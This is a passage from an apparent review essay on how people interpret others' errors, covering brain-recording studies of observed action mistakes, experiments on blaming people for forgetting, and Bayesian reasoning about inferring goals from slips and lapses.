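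These experiments also don't test faulty plans. Someone who wrongly believes that a tax law benefited from a businessman, and says so, has made no error of speech. A listener who "repairs" the sentence will arrive at the true fact but misunderstand what the speaker meant. A person might also say "an amusing antidote" because they think that is the word for a funny story. The listener recovers the intended meaning as easily as after a slip, and the model of Clark and colleagues would record the same substitution in both cases. An experimenter could tell the two cases apart by having the speaker tell a second story. Someone who slipped will probably say "anecdote" the next time, while someone who learned the wrong word will say "antidote" again.

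## Brain responses to observed errors and blame for forgetting

In the maze and word tasks, people often noticed that an agent had erred but could not name the kind of error. They might still react differently to different kinds. Indirect evidence comes from recordings of people's brain activity as they watch someone else make an error, and from judgements of how much to blame a person who forgets. Few of the researchers set out to compare slips, lapses and planning mistakes, so their results need some interpretation.

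### Wrong grips and cut ropes

Many of the brain studies use electroencephalography (EEG), which records small changes in voltage through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers average many recordings of the same kind of event, such as a hand touching a cup, to see the typical response over the next second. These averages often include the P3, a positive peak about 300 milliseconds after something unexpected or relevant to the person's task.

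Van Elk, Bousardt and colleagues (2012) used this method in *Using Goal- and Grip-Related Information for Understanding the Correctness of Other’s Actions* to compare errors in what a person grasps with errors in how they grasp it. They showed 19 students photographs of someone using pairs of everyday objects, such as a bubble blower and a bottle of soap. The person might wrongly pick up the soap first, or hold the blower by its opening instead of its handle. For each pair, the object was wrong half of the time, and so was the grip. After every sequence, the students answered a question about either the object or the grip.

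The researchers had enough clean recordings from 14 of the students. A wrong object changed the brain response from about 200 milliseconds after the grasp appeared, and a wrong grip changed it from about 360 milliseconds. The wrong object had the larger effect between 300 and 520 milliseconds, and the wrong grip did after 740 milliseconds. The researchers think the earlier response reflects a shift of attention to where the hand should have gone, and the later one reflects the discovery that the hand and the object don't fit together.

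The students' brains therefore responded differently depending on which part of the action was wrong. Some of the difference in timing is unavoidable, because an observer has to see which object a hand is holding before judging the grip. Wrong grips also seem to have been harder to spot, since the students made more errors on questions about them. More importantly, neither error corresponds to a slip, a lapse or a planning mistake. A photograph of someone picking up the soap first would look the same whether they had reached for the wrong thing or didn't know how to blow bubbles.

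*Early modulation of intra-cortical inhibition during the observation of action mistakes* (Cardellicchio, Hilt and colleagues, 2018) compared a person's error with a failure the person did not cause. Nineteen volunteers saw a finished knot, then eight pictures of someone tying it. In some trials, the fifth picture showed the person passing the rope through the loop from above instead of below, which would make the knot come apart. In others, the rope suddenly appeared in two pieces.

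The researchers used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a magnetic pulse through the scalp activates the brain underneath. A pulse over the area that controls the hand makes a finger muscle twitch. A weaker pulse three milliseconds earlier normally makes the twitch smaller, and the size of this reduction shows how strongly nearby brain cells are inhibiting movement.

Inhibition fell 120 milliseconds after the wrong pass of the rope and 240 milliseconds after the cut rope. This contradicts the idea that watching an error sets off the same braking as making one, because inhibition would then have risen. Cardellicchio and colleagues attribute the fall to a mismatch between what the observers predicted and what they saw. They suggest the effect came later for the cut rope because observers had to work out that the plan was no longer feasible.

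If so, surprise explains both responses, which differ only in timing. That difference may be real, but it distinguishes a person's clumsiness or ignorance from a broken rope. It doesn't show whether someone who passes the rope the wrong way slipped or had learned the knot incorrectly. The observers also had no goal to infer, because they had already seen the finished knot.

Desmet and Brass compared intentional and unintentional unusual actions, a distinction closer to the one an observer needs. Cardellicchio and colleagues report that the study found the two kinds of action activated different parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain. An observer who thinks an odd action was intentional has reason to look for a different goal, while one who thinks it was accidental can keep the original guess. The location of the activity does not show which of these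 the observers did.

### Errors or surprises?

Most errors are unexpected, so an apparent brain response to an error may be a response to surprise. Albrecht and Bellebaum (2020), in *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions*, tried to separate the two with a shell game. They analysed EEG recordings from 33 people who watched a fictitious player follow a ball hidden under one of two moving shells. In half of the trials, the ball switched shells, which the observers could see but the player supposedly could not.

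A tricked player who points to the empty shell makes a planning mistake, because he acts on a false belief. Observers expected this mistake, so they were more surprised when he found the ball than when he missed it. Their expectations were generally weaker when the shells moved fast, because the player would have to guess more often. Speed did not change which choices were right or wrong, so it should have affected a response to surprise but not a response to the player's error.

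About 160 milliseconds after the player chose, the observers' brains responded more strongly to less expected choices. This is modest evidence that the response reflects surprise rather than error, because the researchers had predicted the pattern in a later response, which did not show it, and expectation accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the earlier one.

Albrecht and Bellebaum later studied pianists in *Slip or fallacy?* (2023). The study compares small errors, one white key away from the right note, with large ones, two keys away. Despite its title, it does not compare slips with mistakes. In the first experiment, 21 pianists played short pieces. About the time they pressed a wrong key, their brains produced a negative voltage that was stronger for large errors than for small ones.

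In the second experiment, 23 pianists who had learned one of the pieces by heart watched silent videos of other people playing it. Their brains responded more to wrong notes than to right ones, but the response did not differ significantly between small and large errors. The videos contained 6,600 isolated correct notes and only 500 isolated errors of these two sizes, counting repeated showings, and the researchers found that the rarity of the errors could explain the result just as well as their wrongness could. The observers may also have missed the difference in size, since they were trying to count the errors and were off by an average of 5.6 per video.

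The pianists' errors could have supported a more useful comparison. Each player performed every piece ten times, so the researchers could tell an occasional wrong note from one that the player got wrong nearly every time, presumably because they had learned it wrongly. The researchers excluded these repeated errors when analysing the players' own brain responses. The observers, however, saw only one performance by each player, so they could not tell the two kinds of error apart.

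If the brain responds to observed errors only because they are rare, the response should disappear when errors are common. In *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents*, Musco, Sacheli and colleagues (2025) used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. Twenty-four people took turns playing notes with an on-screen partner, either a human hand or a mechanical device, that played the wrong note half of the time. In one condition the two shared the goal of playing a short melody, and in the other the partner's note did not affect the participant's score.

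Wrong notes produced more brain activity than right ones in several regions, including the insula and parts of the frontal cortex. The researchers point out that many of these regions also respond to unexpected events. A coloured cue had told participants which note the partner was supposed to play, so a wrong note could be unexpected even though wrong notes were as common as right ones.

Sharing a goal affected people's behaviour more than whether their partner was human or mechanical. After a partner's error, participants slowed down by about 9 per cent of their average reaction time when they shared the partner's goal and 4 per cent when they did not, with no significant difference between human and mechanical partners. They may simply have cared more about an error that lost them a point.

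Musco and colleagues also trained a computer program to tell from brain activity whether the human or the machine had made the error. It was right in 71 per cent of cases when the goal was shared, and in 58 per cent when it was not, which is not reliably better than guessing. Each condition had 48 images, so those are 34 and 28 correct answers, and the contrast between the conditions is weaker than it sounds.

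The computer's and the human partner's errors had different causes, though the researchers did not design the experiment to study this difference. They had told participants that the computer was programmed to make errors sometimes, so its wrong notes were in a sense deliberate, whereas the human partner would have pressed the wrong button or forgotten what the colour meant. But participants were only moderately convinced that a human was playing, and the program could have been detecting any other difference in how they thought about a person and a machine.

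### Surprise without a change of belief

Even a perfect measure of surprise would not show that an observer had changed their mind about the goal. The earlier driving example makes this easy to see. The neighbour is 70 per cent confident that the driver wants fish, and each wrong action has a 1 in 60 chance. The overall probability of an action is its probability under each goal, weighted by the neighbour's confidence in that goal:

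$$P(\text{road home})=0.7\times\tfrac{1}{60}+0.3\times0.95\approx30\%$$

$$P(\text{third road})=0.7\times\tfrac{1}{60}+0.3\times\tfrac{1}{60}\approx1.7\%$$

The road home is only mildly surprising, but it reduces the neighbour's confidence from 70 to 4 per cent. The third road, which leads to neither place, is much more surprising but leaves that confidence unchanged. A brain response that tracked surprise would therefore be largest for the action that provides no evidence about the goal.

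Surprise could still help test an observer's error model. Suppose the neighbour already knows the driver wants fish, and the driver takes a wrong turn. If the neighbour expects capture errors, a turn onto the usual road home should be less surprising than an equally costly turn onto an unfamiliar road. An observer with a single noise setting should find them equally surprising. None of the recordings described here included that comparison. To find out whether people also revised their guess about the goal, researchers would have to leave the goal uncertain and ask about it.

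### Blame for accidents and forgetting

Blame is more closely tied to why someone failed, because people don't judge only the outcome. Earlier research on moral judgement, including Cushman (2008) and Young and colleagues (2007), found that people hold someone less responsible for doing wrong by mistake than for doing it deliberately. To make that distinction, an observer has to separate what the person did from what they meant to do.

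Murray, Murray and colleagues (2019), in *Responsibility for forgetting*, argue that forgetting is neither a mistake nor an accident. You make a mistake when you act on a false belief, such as stepping on someone's foot because you took it for part of the train. It is an accident if the train lurches and throws you onto the foot. A person who forgets an errand need not believe anything false, and may drive home intentionally.

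Their experiments use a story about a man much like the fish buyer. Randy promises his wife to stop at a shop on the way home for ingredients for a friend's birthday cake. A phone call gets him thinking about something else, and he drives past the shop. The researchers varied how much he cared about the errand and how stressful the call was. In the second version, for example, he learns either that he is about to lose his job or that he has probably missed a promotion that would have paid for a holiday.

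The first two experiments, with 281 and 399 people, used this errand. In the third, 387 people read that Randy forgot to submit a travel form after hearing either that his father was in hospital or that his brother could not come to a football game. People blamed him less when he was under more stress. After controlling for how much he cared, stress accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in blame in the first experiment, 15 per cent in the second and 36 per cent in the third. People generally still held him somewhat responsible despite the stress.

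How much he cared had a smaller and less consistent effect. In the first two experiments, people blamed him more when he cared less, but caring explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in blame. In the third, caring had no significant effect on blame, though people still thought he should feel guiltier if he had cared less. Murray and colleagues state in their abstract that care does not affect responsibility, a stronger claim than their data support.

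Every version of the story involved forgetting, so these experiments can't show whether Randy would have been blamed more if he had driven past the shop on purpose. In *Forgetting and blame*, Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) ran seven preregistered experiments with 6,181 participants to test whether forgetting works as an excuse. People who attributed a failure to forgetting were usually blamed more than they otherwise would have been, and the excuse also affected judgements about compensation.

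Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong propose preventability as the explanation. Participants tended to think that a person who forgot could and should have prevented the failure, and these judgements statistically accounted for the extra blame. Forgetting reduced blame when the failure seemed harder to prevent because the person had made an effort to remember or had a cognitive impairment. Stress may have reduced Randy's blame for the same reason.

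These results are good evidence that people treat forgetting as a distinct cause of failure. They are weaker evidence that people can recognise a lapse when they see one, because in these cases somebody has already said that the person forgot. A neighbour who sees a driver go past the fish store is not told why. If the driver later says he forgot, the neighbour must also decide whether to believe him, since people sometimes claim to have forgotten what they chose not to do.

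Blame is also an imperfect guide to what an observer believes. In *The Catch-22 Of Forgetfulness*, Irving, Murray and colleagues told 240 people that Randy had burned a friend's birthday cake because his mind was elsewhere. They described him as generally forgetful or conscientious, and as having a lot of control or little control over his thoughts that day. On a seven-point scale, blame averaged about 5.1 when he had a lot of control and 3.7 when he had little. Whether he was usually forgetful made no significant difference. The researchers found the same pattern in a second study about a man who missed his bus stop.

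Later studies left out how much control the forgetful man had that day. People assumed that he had less control over his thoughts, which reduced blame, but they also saw forgetfulness as a character flaw, which increased it. The two effects cancelled out, so measuring only blame could wrongly suggest that people had ignored his character. For goal inference, a forgetful character should make a lapse a more credible explanation for a missed errand, whatever its effect on blame.

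### Forgetting as a sign of priorities

People may also take forgetting as evidence of how much someone cared. The University of Aberdeen's project description, *The Psychology of Being Forgotten*, calls this a reasonable inference, because people remember things better when they care about and pay attention to them.

Bayes' rule supports this. The earlier formula for lapses used one chance of forgetting for every driver who wanted fish. Suppose instead that half of the people who promise to run an errand care about it a great deal and forget 2 per cent of the time, while the other half care little and forget 10 per cent of the time. These figures are invented. If someone forgets, the probability that they cared little is

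$$\frac{0.5\times0.10}{0.5\times0.10+0.5\times0.02}\approx83\%$$

A good excuse weakens the inference. If terrible news raises the rate of forgetting to 40 per cent among people who care little and 30 per cent among people who care a great deal, the probability that the person cares little falls to 57 per cent. The news makes forgetting likely either way, so forgetting is weaker evidence of how much the person cared.

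One result from the second experiment by Murray and colleagues fits this reasoning. Participants rated how much Randy cared about the ingredients, mainly to check that they had understood the story. When the story described him as not caring, they rated his concern at 2.33 out of 7 if he had just heard that he would lose his job, and 1.71 if he had only missed a promotion. The difference did not reappear in the third experiment. These ratings are also a poor test of the reasoning, because participants had already read how much he cared, and no version showed him remembering.

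In *On Being Forgotten*, Ray, Gomillion and colleagues directly tested whether people treat forgetting as a sign that someone or something is unimportant to the person who forgot. In the first of four studies, 56 students kept a diary for two weeks and recorded 461 occasions on which someone had forgotten something about them. For each one, they rated how important they felt to that person compared with before. The second study created experiences of being remembered or forgotten under controlled conditions, and the last two asked third parties to judge other people's forgetting.

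The results supported the idea that people take forgetting as a sign of lower importance. They also supported the researchers' prediction that the explanation matters, since people have less reason to see forgetting as indifference when they can attribute it to distraction or general absent-mindedness. Surprisingly, the researchers found no evidence that the effect depended on how close the relationship was. In the University of Aberdeen's *Forget about it*, Ray adds that people tend to make excuses for those who forget them, and that any one event usually has a small effect.

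Most of the diary incidents did not resemble a forgotten errand. In 223, someone forgot a personal detail such as the student's name or subject, and in 122, someone forgot part of an earlier conversation or meeting. Only 40 involved a forgotten promise, and 17 involved a failure to include the student in an activity. The students were also judging how much they mattered to someone, which is not quite the same as how much that person wanted to achieve a goal. A friend who forgets to come to the library may value the friendship but have little interest in studying.

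The inference affects an observer's view of how much someone wanted a goal more than his view of what the goal was. If the neighbour learns that the driver forgot the fish, he can be sure that fish was the goal and still conclude that the driver did not want it very much. He would then think the driver less likely to turn round on remembering it, even if that happened at the next junction.
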